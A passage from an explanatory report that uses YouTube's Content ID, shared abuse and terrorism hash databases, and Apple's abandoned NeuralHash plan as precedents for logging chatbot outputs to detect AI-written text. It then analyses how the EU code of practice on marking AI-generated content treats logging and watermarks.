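The uploader wins if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't answer in time, so an overturned claim may have been valid. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 disputed claims in which the claimants released eight and let 21 lapse. Some of the 21 may have been valid claims on videos that earned too little to justify a response. But claimants who cannot justify a claim also have good reason to stay silent, since they lose little by letting it lapse.

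### Why few disputes do not mean few errors

A dispute rate of half a percent is weaker evidence of Content ID's accuracy than it first appears. Many claims are certainly right, such as those against people who used a hit song without permission. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives dispute rates of 0.54% for automatic claims and 1.13% for manual ones. The difference could mean that software makes fewer errors than people, or that people make the claims in harder cases, such as short clips.

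But uploaders have reasons to leave a wrong claim alone. In most cases the video stays online and only the advertising money goes to the claimant, so someone who earns nothing from advertising loses no money. Someone who depends on the channel for income risks more by objecting, because the claimant can file a removal request at any time during the dispute. YouTube also warns of penalties for repeated or malicious disputes and suggests that people who are unsure get legal advice.

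Some uploaders seem to give up too early. In 2023, about 94% of those who lost a dispute did not appeal, although 54% of appeals succeeded. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases, so the others would have won less often, but some would still have won.

Other complaints never enter the statistics. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines creators who publish videos about claims they consider wrong. When YouTube released its first figures in 2021, the digital rights group EFF pointed out that dissatisfied users cannot easily leave because YouTube is in practice "the only game in town". In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, Keller (2021) read the same figures as proof that the filter blocks too much.

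The dispute rate is weak evidence of how many claims were wrong, because the published totals for 2025 are consistent with error rates of both 1% and 5%. At 1%, there would have been 25 million wrong claims, and uploaders would have overturned about a third of them. At 5%, there would have been 125 million, and uploaders would have overturned about 7%.

### An audit with known answers

Measuring Content ID's error rate requires uploads whose copyright status is known in advance. Arnórsson and colleagues made 15,740 videos with blank screens and musical soundtracks, uploaded them privately, and recorded every claim. Their paper is still a preliminary draft, but it is the first large independent test of the system.

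One group of 4,000 videos contained 30-second extracts from copyrighted commercial recordings. Content ID claimed 2,186 of them, and 97.9% of the claims were for the right work. The team attributes most of the missing claims to gaps in the database and owners who do not take part, because a similar Google program had recognised at least 90% of test recordings, even from short, degraded clips.

A second group of 790 videos contained performances of old classical music that was out of copyright. The recordings had open licences, which make them ineligible for Content ID under YouTube's rules. Content ID still claimed 359 of the videos, or 45%. Of the 417 claims, 386 named the right composition, but all 417 matched the wrong recording. A 1960s performance of a Bach suite, for example, might be identified as a 2010 recording by another artist.

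The team chose music that makes errors likely, so the 45% is not an error rate for YouTube as a whole. Two orchestras playing the same Haydn symphony sound much alike. Content ID detects what the recordings have in common, but whether a claim is valid depends on whose performance it is. Retrieval detectors have the same difficulty with similar answers written independently to a common question.

Many of the errors came from the ownership data. YouTube does not require owners to supply a copyright's expiry date, so claims do not end automatically when a work enters the public domain. In a third test, the team looked at early twentieth-century compositions that were still in copyright in the EU. Of 641 claim records for works whose American copyright had expired, 315 (49%) still applied in the United States. Owners appear to set the countries for a composer's whole catalogue instead of checking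 each piece, and a better fingerprint could not correct that.

### References that should not be in the database

YouTube's guidance lists many kinds of unsuitable reference, and the best-known errors involve several of them. Sebastian Tomczak, a musician in Australia, uploaded a ten-hour video of white noise he had made, and it received five copyright claims. BBC's *White noise video on YouTube hit by five copyright claims* reports that the claimants included publishers of white noise for sleep therapy. EFF's *Ten Hours of Static Gets Five Copyright Notices* reports that every claimant chose to take the advertising money. White noise recordings sound much alike, so a match is almost no evidence of copying. Short, conventional sentences cause a similar problem in a text database.

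The music professor Ulrich Kaiser received Content ID claims on recordings that were out of copyright in Germany. After he successfully contested one claim, he opened a test account and uploaded more. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* describes repeated claims on his uploads of music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, despite his earlier success.

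Some references are mostly legitimate but include someone else's material. YouTube describes a case in which a news channel submitted footage that NASA had released from a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own. In another of YouTube's examples, a talk show plays a film clip and registers the whole episode, which could lead to a claim on the film-maker's official upload. The equivalent in a text database is a chatbot answer that quotes a poem or a newspaper article.

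YouTube's *Best practices for references* tells owners to exclude third-party material, such as public-domain footage, from their reference files. A YouTube team also uses software to look for suspicious reference files. When it finds one, the owner can cut the disputed part, withdraw the file or ask for another review. If the owner doesn't respond, YouTube deletes the file and releases every claim that came from it. This corrects the error for everyone, including people who never objected. An AI company could do the same with a stored output that turned out to be human writing, if it had recorded which searches matched that output.

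### The MediaMuv fraud

The largest known abuse of Content ID involved correct matches to music that the claimants did not own. Webster Batista Fernandez and Jose Teran looked for Latin music that nobody was yet earning money from on YouTube. Their company, MediaMuv, had no direct access to Content ID. In April 2017 they signed a contract with an intermediary that did, and declared that MediaMuv owned the music they supplied. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021) reports that they also used forged documents in which artists appeared to give them the rights.

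The two men falsely claimed more than 50,000 song titles and received about $23.4 million, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023). The indictment had listed about $20.8 million in payments to them from the intermediary. Both pleaded guilty, and in 2023 the court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46 months. After roughly 800 artists came forward, restitution was set at $3,365,352.85, about a seventh of what the men had taken, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*.

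In 2017 an uploader complained on a Google support forum that MediaMuv was claiming videos from several channels, and the thread received more than 150 replies. The fraud still went on until at least April 2021. A successful dispute would have released the claim on one video but left the reference in the database to produce more claims. The fraud also took in less than $500 per title on average over about four years, so many of the real owners may not have noticed.

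A similar but much smaller scheme came to light in 2026. Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, performs traditional songs that nobody owns, but she has rights in her recordings of them. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports that on 25 March someone uploaded videos through Vydia, a distributor with Content ID access, and used them to claim several of hers. The uploaded videos were never public. YouTube then told Campbell that she was sharing her revenue with "the copyright owners" of the music. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, thinks someone noticed that her recordings were not in the industry's recognition databases and registered them first. The false entry made Campbell look like the copier, much as a paraphrase planted in an output database can make the real author look like one.

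Vydia released the claims and banned the user. LaManna defended the company's record by saying that only 0.02% of its more than 6 million claims, or about 1,200, had proved invalid. That figure can include only the errors that someone discovered. Restricting access to Content ID did not prevent either scheme, because each operator went through a company that already had it.

### How stored AI text would differ

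YouTube limits who may add references to Content ID. An AI company could not protect its output database this way, because every chatbot user adds to it. But unlike YouTube, the company generates each output itself and knows exactly when. Nobody could add text under a false name, as MediaMuv did with other people's songs, and the dates would expose a paraphrase of an essay planted after the essay was handed in. YouTube cannot rely on dates this way, because an owner may register a song years after other people have uploaded it.

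Dates would not help a student whose own essay was in the database because a language model had proofread it. As with the claims on classical music, the search could find the right entry and still mislead a university about who wrote the text. A provider that published only the accuracy of its search would omit what matters most to the student, which is how often a correct match leads to a wrong conclusion about authorship.

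Privacy makes matching errors harder to correct with stored AI text than with Content ID. Copyright owners choose to submit their references to Content ID, and most of the works are already public. An uploader sees the title and the claimant's name but cannot hear the reference recording, and even Arnórsson's team could not always tell whether a claim resulted from a bad match or a mislabelled file. YouTube could usually play the matching passage to the uploader without revealing anything private. A chatbot provider, by contrast, stores private conversations by default. If the match came from a stranger's account, an accused writer would probably have to rely on a neutral reviewer to check it.

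On YouTube, a claimant who doesn't answer an uploader's dispute within 30 days loses the claim, though many uploaders never file a dispute. Missed deadlines probably account for many of the 8.66 million reversals. A student whose university receives a match from a text detector has no such protection, and could fail the course while the provider ignores requests for the record. A university could adopt a similar rule and drop the match as evidence if nobody produces the stored text and its date by a fixed deadline.

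## Shared hash databases for abuse and terrorist material

Content ID checks uploads to one company's site. Competing companies use shared lists of hashes to find child abuse images, terrorist propaganda and intimate pictures posted without consent, so that each can recognise files another has already identified. These lists are the closest precedent for a service that could check one text against the outputs of several AI providers.

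### Matching without exchanging files

Suppose a company finds an illegal picture on its site. It computes the picture's hash and adds the hash to the shared list. When someone uploads the same picture to another member's site, that member's software computes the same hash and finds it on the list. Nobody has to send the picture or reveal who posted it.

Cryptographic hashes recognise only exact copies, so the lists also use perceptual hashes. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid. PhotoDNA converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size and divides it into 36 squares. It then records four numbers describing how the brightness changes across each square. These 144 numbers change little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, and two pictures match if their numbers are close enough.

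The comparison is simpler with PDQ, a free alternative from Meta, because a PDQ hash is a string of 256 zeros and ones. The distance between two hashes is the number of positions in which they differ:

$$d(h,h')=\sum_{i=1}^{256}|h_i-h'_i|$$

Meta suggests treating two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer positions. If every digit were a coin toss, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 positions, with a standard deviation of 8, so a chance match would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. The hashes of real pictures are less random than coin tosses. For example, two mostly blank images may have similar hashes.

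Perceptual hashes also reveal more than cryptographic ones. In 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a neural network to turn PhotoDNA hashes back into blurry approximations of the pictures. GIFCT, the industry body that runs the terrorism database, however, describes a hash as a number from which nobody can recreate the original. Anyone sharing perceptual hashes or embeddings of private text would have to treat them as sensitive.

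### Three lists and how they are checked

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American non-profit that collects reports of child abuse material. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) began in 2017 as an alliance of Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, serves adults whose intimate pictures someone has shared or threatened to share. The figures below come from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) and UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*.

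| | NCMEC | GIFCT | StopNCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | NCMEC's analysts | Member companies and GIFCT | The people in the pictures |
| Check before entry | At least three reviews | The company's own review | None |
| Result of a match | Removal and a report to NCMEC | Each company decides | The platform reviews the picture |
| Size | 12.1 million hashes | 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 items | 2 million images |

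American companies must tell NCMEC about abuse images they become aware of, and NCMEC passes the reports to the police in the country concerned. Companies can choose whether to search with NCMEC's list, and 78 had access to it at the end of 2025. Lists work well here because people keep reposting the same files. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times in 20 years.

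Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keeps a similar list, which held about 3.2 million hashes at the end of 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*. Human assessors grade every image on the list, and a separate team checks their work.

GIFCT's members label what they add, for example as graphic violence or recruitment. When another member finds a match, it looks at the file and applies its own rules, so adding an entry does not remove anything by itself. The database has about six times as many hashes as items because people upload many slightly altered copies. The killers' footage of a 2022 murder in Udaipur, India, accounts for nearly 120,000 hashes. At the end of 2025, 23 of GIFCT's 39 members were using the database or preparing to use it.

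With StopNCII, a person selects a picture and their phone or computer computes its hash. Only the hash leaves the device, and StopNCII sends it to participating platforms. Nobody can therefore check whether the picture belongs on the list until a copy appears on a platform, where a reviewer can look at it. If a politician submitted an embarrassing news photograph, the reviewer could see that it was not an intimate picture. NCMEC offers a similar service, Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18. In 2025 it received over 130,000 requests covering more than 273,000 images and videos.

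### Known pictures and new ones

Hash matching can find only material that somebody has already identified. To look for new abuse images, companies use classifiers, which estimate from an image's content whether it is likely to be illegal and make a different kind of mistake than hash matching does.

In 2022 the New York Times reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a doctor's appointment. Google's classifier flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. His pictures were new, so no hash list could have contained them. Classifiers will probably matter more as AI produces new images. NCMEC has identified more than 158,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos since 2023.

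Farid puts PhotoDNA's error rate at about one in 50 billion. This figure estimates how often two different pictures match by coincidence, and it does not cover pictures that were listed by mistake or were legal where the user lived. LinkedIn, which uses PhotoDNA, reported 75 accounts to European authorities in the second half of 2021 after finding matches with known abuse images. According to EFF, manual review confirmed 31 of these cases.

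At Farid's rate, LinkedIn would have had to scan about 2 trillion pictures to get the other 44 by coincidence. Either the true rate was much higher or, more probably, the software matched the pictures correctly and the reviewers disagreed with the list. Differences between national laws may explain some of the disagreement. NCMEC had the company Concentrix audit its list in 2023, and the auditors confirmed that 99.99% of the entries met the American legal definition. The European case is too small to measure anything, but it is another example of a correct match leading to a doubtful conclusion.

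LinkedIn reported its figures under a temporary 2021 EU law that let messaging services scan for abuse voluntarily and required them to report the results. In its December 2023 report on the law, the European Commission found the data insufficient to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. Companies had counted different things, and some measured errors by how many decisions users got overturned on appeal. As with Content ID, that method misses errors that users did not appeal.

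Police figures appear to show far more errors. Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which obtained the data, 852 (20%) contained abuse material and police classed 471 (11%) as false positives. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged about 52% relevant under German criminal law.

These shares are not error rates for hash matching, because the referrals combine hash matches, classifier flags and user complaints, and a report can be useless to the police even when the picture is illegal. In 2025 more than 10% of companies' reports to NCMEC did not contain enough information to establish where the offence took place. NCMEC also received 1.1 million reports from Amazon about suspected material in AI training data, none of which identified an offender or victim that police could pursue.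 NCMEC's figures do not include the share of referrals that proved relevant. To measure how well its list worked, a company would have to record which method produced each report and follow the report to its outcome, and no published data includes both.

### The dispute over GIFCT

Most people agree about what belongs on a list of child abuse images, but the same terrorist footage can be propaganda on one page and evidence of a crime on another. A hash doesn't include the caption or the reason for posting, so a member that removed every match without reviewing it would remove a journalist's post as well as a recruiter's.

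In a 2019 paper for EFF, Syrian Archive and the video rights group WITNESS, Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues argued that a shared database multiplies such mistakes, because a wrong entry from one company can affect users of all the others. They contrasted NCMEC's list, which has law enforcement oversight, with GIFCT's, which human rights groups could not inspect. They also reported that at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations had become unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019, including 381 that recorded airstrikes on hospitals and other medical facilities.

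The loss of the videos is serious, but it is weak evidence against GIFCT. YouTube had flagged thousands of Syrian channels with its own machine-learning software, and the paper does not trace any of the missing videos to the shared database. However, GIFCT's members make the same kind of judgement when they add entries, so similar mistakes could spread through the database. Restoring a video is nearly impossible when the person who posted it is dead, under arrest or without email. Human Rights Watch's *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (2020) called for an independent body to preserve removed material for investigators, which would reduce the harm even if platforms kept making errors.

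GIFCT's database at first covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, GIFCT added footage made by attackers. GIFCT (2021) then extended its criteria to attackers' manifestos, which led to further additions such as extremist groups' branded publications.

Critics disagree about whether GIFCT was right to widen its database. An article from GNET (2021), a research network that GIFCT funds, argued that relying on the sanctions list biased the database by leaving out violent extremists who were not on the list. GIFCT also says it wants to correct a bias towards Islamist extremism in counterterrorism generally. Others worry about how far the widening will go. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of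 a discussion among companies and rights groups, warns that definitions of terrorism differ between countries and that governments are taking more interest in the lists. A narrow list is easier to defend against such pressure, but it omits some violent groups. About three quarters of the labelled behaviour in GIFCT's database is now "glorification", which takes more judgement to identify than footage of a killing.

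GIFCT replies that it sets the criteria and lets each company decide what to do with a match. In 2022 it took over management of the database from Meta and withdrew access from five companies that had never joined. It commissioned a human rights assessment and reports its progress on the assessment's 47 recommendations. Members can mark an entry as wrong, and everyone with access can see the comment.

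The feedback system has found errors, but members rarely use it. GIFCT (2022) reported that by late 2022 members had commented on 34,014 hashes, or 1.6% of the total, and that 6% of those hashes did not meet the criteria. This 6% cannot be applied to the whole database, because members probably comment most on entries that look doubtful. Two of the disputed hashes came from a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit, and the company that had added them removed them. GIFCT (2025) reported feedback on about 2% of hashes at the end of 2024, and the share was the same a year later.

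GIFCT cannot check the entries itself because it never receives the files. For its 2022 audit, it asked several members to review random samples of their own hashes. They found that a "very small number" had the wrong label and that even fewer did not belong in the database, but GIFCT published no percentages. Some members had already deleted the original files under their retention rules, so nobody could check those hashes. GIFCT generally keeps such hashes so that members can still find new copies.

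In 2024 researchers from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, led a review with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT promised to carry out its recommendations during 2025. No outsider appears to have compared a sample of the hashes with the original files, though that test would answer the critics. X (formerly Twitter), one of GIFCT's four founders, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work.

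### Apple's plan to match photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known child abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Other companies scanned pictures on their servers. Apple wanted the phone to do the matching, so that the company would learn nothing about customers who had no such images:

1. Apple would build a list from hashes that at least two child protection organisations in different countries had both supplied, and put the same encrypted list on every phone.
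2. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its NeuralHash, Apple's own perceptual hash, and compare it with the list. The encryption would hide the result even from the phone.
3. The phone would upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a small copy of the picture.
4. Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches.
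5. A second hash on Apple's servers would check those photos. A person would then look at the small copies, and Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC if they showed abuse.

The threshold relied on a technique called secret sharing. For each account, the phone would hide a key $k$ in a curve:

$$f(x)=k+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots+a_{29}x^{29}$$

Each matching photo would give Apple one point on the curve. Thirty points determine the curve and therefore the key $k$, while 29 points are consistent with every possible key. With a threshold of two, the curve would be a straight line. If Apple knew only that the line passes through (1, 5), any key would still be possible. A second point at (2, 7) would show that the line meets the vertical axis at 3, which is the key.

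Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, three of 100 million ordinary photos matched the list by mistake. Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, someone with 10,000 photos would have a 1% chance of at least one false match, which is far too high for a system that opens a voucher after a single match. With a threshold of 30 and independent errors, a library of 5 million photos would have less than one chance in 30 trillion of reaching 30 false matches. Errors are not fully independent, since a burst of nearly identical photos could all match together, but the margin was large.

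Within two weeks, a programmer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software. Within hours of its publication, others had made a meaningless grey image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow then searched ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.4 million pictures, and found two pairs of clearly different photographs that shared a hash. Two matches among roughly a trillion possible pairs is about the rate Apple's design allowed for.

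The manufactured collisions were more worrying because they did not depend on chance. An attacker who knew a hash on the list could make 30 harmless-looking pictures with the same hash and send them to a victim, who might save them. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, that the list was encrypted, and that the second hash and the human reviewer would catch such pictures. These defences make it unlikely that the victim would have been reported to the police, though an Apple reviewer might still have seen some of their photos. Altering a real abuse image to escape detection is easier than forging a match, because the attacker only has to change its hash enough that it no longer matches one entry, and can test the result on a phone. Struppek and colleagues showed in 2022 that changes too small to notice were often enough.

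The most damaging objection concerned the expansion of the database rather than its accuracy. More than 90 civil society organisations asked Apple to abandon the plan, arguing that governments would demand the addition of other material, such as protest images. Apple said it would refuse, and the rule requiring hashes to come from two organisations in different countries would have stopped one government from adding entries secretly. But a law could change the rule, and customers could not see which pictures the hashes represented. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it made largely the same argument as its critics, telling a child protection group that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

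### What a shared log of model text could borrow

The most useful feature for detecting AI text would be a single query that reached every provider. A shared service could send an essay to all of them, much as an EU-wide verifier might do for watermarks, and each could search its own database and return an answer without showing its logs to the others. AI companies already cooperate on hashes to some extent. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, although it is not among the members using the hash database.

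The service could send the ten companies an embedding of a student's essay instead of the essay itself. The providers would then all need the same embedding model, just as the users of a shared list of PhotoDNA hashes all need PhotoDNA. Whenever they adopted a better model, each would have to recompute the embeddings of everything it had stored. They would also need to set their thresholds together, because to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%, each of the ten could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of human texts.

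Rules about entries would also help. A provider's software could compare each prompt with the output and exclude or mark any answer that mostly repeated the user's own words. This would protect a student who had asked for proofreading and would not need a human reviewer. If someone showed that a stored text was human writing, the correction could go to every provider, like the comments on GIFCT's entries. GIFCT's difficulty with deleted files suggests that providers should store more than hashes or embeddings, because otherwise nobody could examine a disputed match.

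An outside auditor could test a retrieval-based text detector more thoroughly than START could examine GIFCT's list. Without access to anyone's conversations, the auditor could submit several thousand essays known to be human-written, along with paraphrased outputs from each model, and publish the error rates for each provider and kind of writing.

People could not review every entry in a database of language model outputs. NCMEC's staff labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, and ChatGPT received that many prompts in about eight minutes at the rate OpenAI reported that July. The database would hold everything the models wrote, including private letters and other people's essays, and nobody would have reviewed any of it.

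Text matches are also much harder to review than image matches. A moderator can tell from a picture whether it shows abuse, so a wrong entry in StopNCII usually does little harm, but a teacher cannot tell from an essay who wrote it. The only useful evidence is the stored conversation, which is private.

Apple's threshold would help only a little. A single essay provides one match, but a school could require matches on several pieces of a student's work before acting, which would nearly eliminate chance matches. It would not help a student who had a chatbot correct the grammar in every essay, since all of them would match. That student would also lack the protection that the law gives on abuse images, where what matters is whether the picture is illegal, regardless of who made it.

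One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought refusing to use shared hash lists would probably create greater human rights risks than using them, especially in protecting children and preventing violence. Checking who wrote an essay is a much weaker reason to accept the same risks, and a shared log would also risk exposing the private conversations of everyone who uses a chatbot.

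## The EU code of practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Regulators can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

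The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, define the four requirements:

- An effective method lets people tell the provider's output from other content.
- A reliable one identifies unaltered output accurately, across everything the system generates.
- A robust one still works after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks.
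- Interoperable methods work across providers, whichever technique each has chosen.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They repeat a list from the Act's preamble that includes logging, watermarks and metadata as possible techniques, so the Act itself did not rule out logging or watermarking.

The practical choice was left to a code of practice, which two working groups led by independent experts began drafting in November 2025. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on it. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A company that signs can show that it complies with Article 50 by following the code. One that doesn't sign has to justify its own measures, for instance by comparing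 them with the code's, and can expect more questions from regulators.

### How logging became optional

The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) required signatories to use fingerprinting or logging "where necessary" to compensate for weaknesses in the other marks. It suggested fingerprinting for images and direct logging for text. The condition was vague, but text would often have met it, because copying removes metadata and paraphrasing can erase a watermark. A regulator could have read the draft as requiring every large chatbot company to build a database of its outputs.

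In March, the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turned logging into an "optional supplementary measure". The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, kept logging optional and added that logging alone is not sufficient to meet the requirements.

| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
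|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Required where necessary | Optional | Optional, never enough alone |
| Watermark in text | Required | Required except in very short text | Required above 200 tokens |
| Signed certificate of origin for text | Required | Encouraged | Left out |
| What a log may contain | Not specified | Outputs only | Outputs only |

The chairs of the working groups wrote in March that they had made voluntary the parts of the first draft that went beyond the Act's obligations, but they did not say whether logging was one of them. This would be a reasonable ground for making logging voluntary, since Article 50 requires providers to mark their output and logging does not mark the text. But the preamble mentions logging, which suggests that the obligation may cover it. Under the second draft, signatories were also to weigh privacy, security, scale and cost before using logs, and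 these concerns probably mattered as much as the legal one.

The published comments add little. WITNESS (2026), the video rights group that had criticised the terrorism database, wanted stronger privacy protection in the second draft, but only for metadata, because the drafters had already put privacy conditions on watermarks and logs. It also asked for stronger rules on open-weight models.

The final code accepts a watermark by itself for text that someone can copy out of a chat window, because such text cannot carry metadata. It does not accept a log by itself, even though retrieval survived paraphrasing much better than watermarking in the 2023 tests.

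### Puccetti's ratings

Giovanni Puccetti of Italy's National Research Council finished the European Commission's study of text marking in January 2026, between the first two drafts of the code. He rated five families of methods on several five-step scales. The table shows his descriptions as numbers, with 5 as the best. Structural marking means building a pattern into a model's parameters, as GaussMark does.

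| Property | Watermark | Logging | Signed metadata | Structural marking | Style classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Use on short text | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Strength of the evidence | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Resistance to editing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Use on any subject | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of forging | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of explaining results | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
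| Use across providers | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Logging scores 29 out of 40 and watermarking 28, effectively a tie. The totals are a crude measure, since signed metadata scores highest, at 33, even though anyone can remove it by copying the words. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement, as Puccetti stressed. His summary of established techniques lists only one for logging, the detector that Krishna and colleagues built in 2023. Watermarking was supported by more evidence, including statistical guarantees and Google's use of SynthID.

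The table omits privacy because Puccetti did not rate it. He discussed it separately and considered it the harder of logging's two main problems. Companies could cooperate on searching several databases, which would solve the other problem, but he saw no comparable way to meet the GDPR's right to erasure. If privacy was the deciding factor, the technical scores could not have changed the outcome.

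Puccetti concluded that no single method meets all the requirements, and that none is interoperable without an agreement among providers. He therefore recommended different combinations for different uses:

- A general chatbot should use watermarks and metadata, possibly with logging and a classifier as further checks.
- A customer service bot needs a watermark and perhaps a classifier, since the stakes are too low to justify the cost of a log.
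- Sensitive documents such as AI-written medical reports should carry signed metadata.
- Open-weight models should use structural marking, which works less well but is harder for a user to switch off.

He also expected schools to adopt closed AI systems whose logs tutors could read. In such a system, a teacher could look at a student's conversations directly, without searching for similar text. The log would not include anything the student generated with another chatbot at home.

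### What the code's conditions do to a log

A signatory that chooses to log must give users access to its logging policy and control over what it stores and for how long. This protects privacy but makes logs much less useful for catching people who hide their use of AI, because a student, for example, could tell the provider not to log her essay. The logs are then useful mainly to people who want to keep a record, such as a company checking which of its documents came from a chatbot.

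The code allows logs to contain only outputs. This rules out the proposal by Krishna and colleagues to search prompts as well, which would have caught an essay generated a few sentences at a time. The logs also cannot include the prompts that could clear a wrongly accused writer, although she may still have them in her own chat history.

The European Commission's guidelines limit logs further. They state that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, so providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A log built for detection should therefore not return a user ID. Providers should also delete any other personal data as soon as they no longer need it for detection. That point is hard to determine for a log, because someone could submit a text for checking years after the model wrote it.

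The rules on closing a detector also suit watermarking better than retrieval. A signatory that stops offering its detector without a replacement must give it to the regulators so that they can still check old text. This partly answers Srinivasan's question about providers that close down. A provider that used a watermark would hand over a program and a key, but with a retrieval log, regulators would need the stored outputs of millions of people.

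### Text that needs no mark

The 200-token limit, about 150 words, exempts many chatbot answers. The European Commission's code describes this as the length at which current watermarks reach a basic level of reliability. Retrieval needed only about 50 tokens in the 2023 tests, so a log of outputs would help most with texts of 50 to 200 tokens, the length of many product reviews and social media posts. Someone could in principle assemble an unmarked essay from 150-token answers, but a provider will probably watermark from the first word because it cannot easily know in advance how long an answer will be.

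The Act also exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user supplied. The guidelines treat grammar correction and translation as exempt. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that go beyond grammar and minor polishing to change a text's style, structure and meaning.

The exemption still allows marking, and Claude's translations will probably carry a watermark anyway. A positive result therefore does not show that a text is artificial in the Act's sense. A retrieval log would cause more of these mismatches because it would also contain proofread essays.

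AI rewrites also need a mark, so an essay written by ChatGPT and reworded by Claude may lose OpenAI's watermark but should gain Anthropic's. People can still avoid a watermark by rewording the text with an open-weight model that doesn't add one. The code encourages, but does not require, companies that supply models to other providers to build in a watermark.

According to the guidelines, Article 50 does not cover source code, including comments that form part of it. This exempts one of the hardest kinds of text to watermark. OpenAI's decision to mark text from Codex may therefore go further than the law requires, depending on how much of that text is code.

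Providers do not have to mark anything generated before 2 August 2026, but a provider that kept its older outputs could still search them for matches.

### Error rates and access to detectors

The code sets no maximum error rate, so it would allow OpenAI's target of 1%. Signatories must measure how accuracy varies with the length and type of text, and must test their methods against changes such as swapped words, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. They can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

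The drafters also dropped a safeguard for people facing a false accusation. In the European Commission's second draft, signatories had to indicate, where feasible, how confident they were in a result. In the final version, they have to state which technique produced the result, and may add how much of the text came from the model. A teacher could therefore receive a positive result with no way to tell that the match was weak.

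Another provision would help an accused writer a little. Anyone who runs a check can ask for a digitally signed record of the result, with the time, the detector used and a hash of the text. A student given this record could hash the essay she handed in and see whether the university had tested that exact text.

The code normally requires detectors to be free and open to the public, but it makes an exception for detectors of watermarks in copied text, because their results may mislead people. Providers can limit these detectors to verified experts, including regulators, the police, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, until better methods become available. Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions follow this pattern.

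The exception mentions watermarks but not logs, and the code does not make clear whether a provider would have to open a log search to the public. The glossary defines detection mechanisms as tests for watermarks and signed metadata, so a provider could argue that the duty does not extend to logs. Public access would make it much easier to look for details of other people's conversations.

Providers must delete texts submitted for checking as soon as the check is finished. They may keep minimal records, such as traffic logs, for a limited period to prevent abuse. The second draft allowed them to fingerprint or log submitted texts in a way that protected privacy, but the final version omits this permission. A signatory could therefore not easily run a system like SEFD, which recognises paraphrases by keeping earlier submissions.

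### Asking every provider at once

Puccetti proposed a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, which providers could join voluntarily. It would work in three steps:

1. A person submits a text through a public website.
2. The verifier looks for signed metadata and, if it is authentic, shows what it contains.
3. Otherwise the verifier sends the text to every participating provider, and each runs its own test and returns the result.

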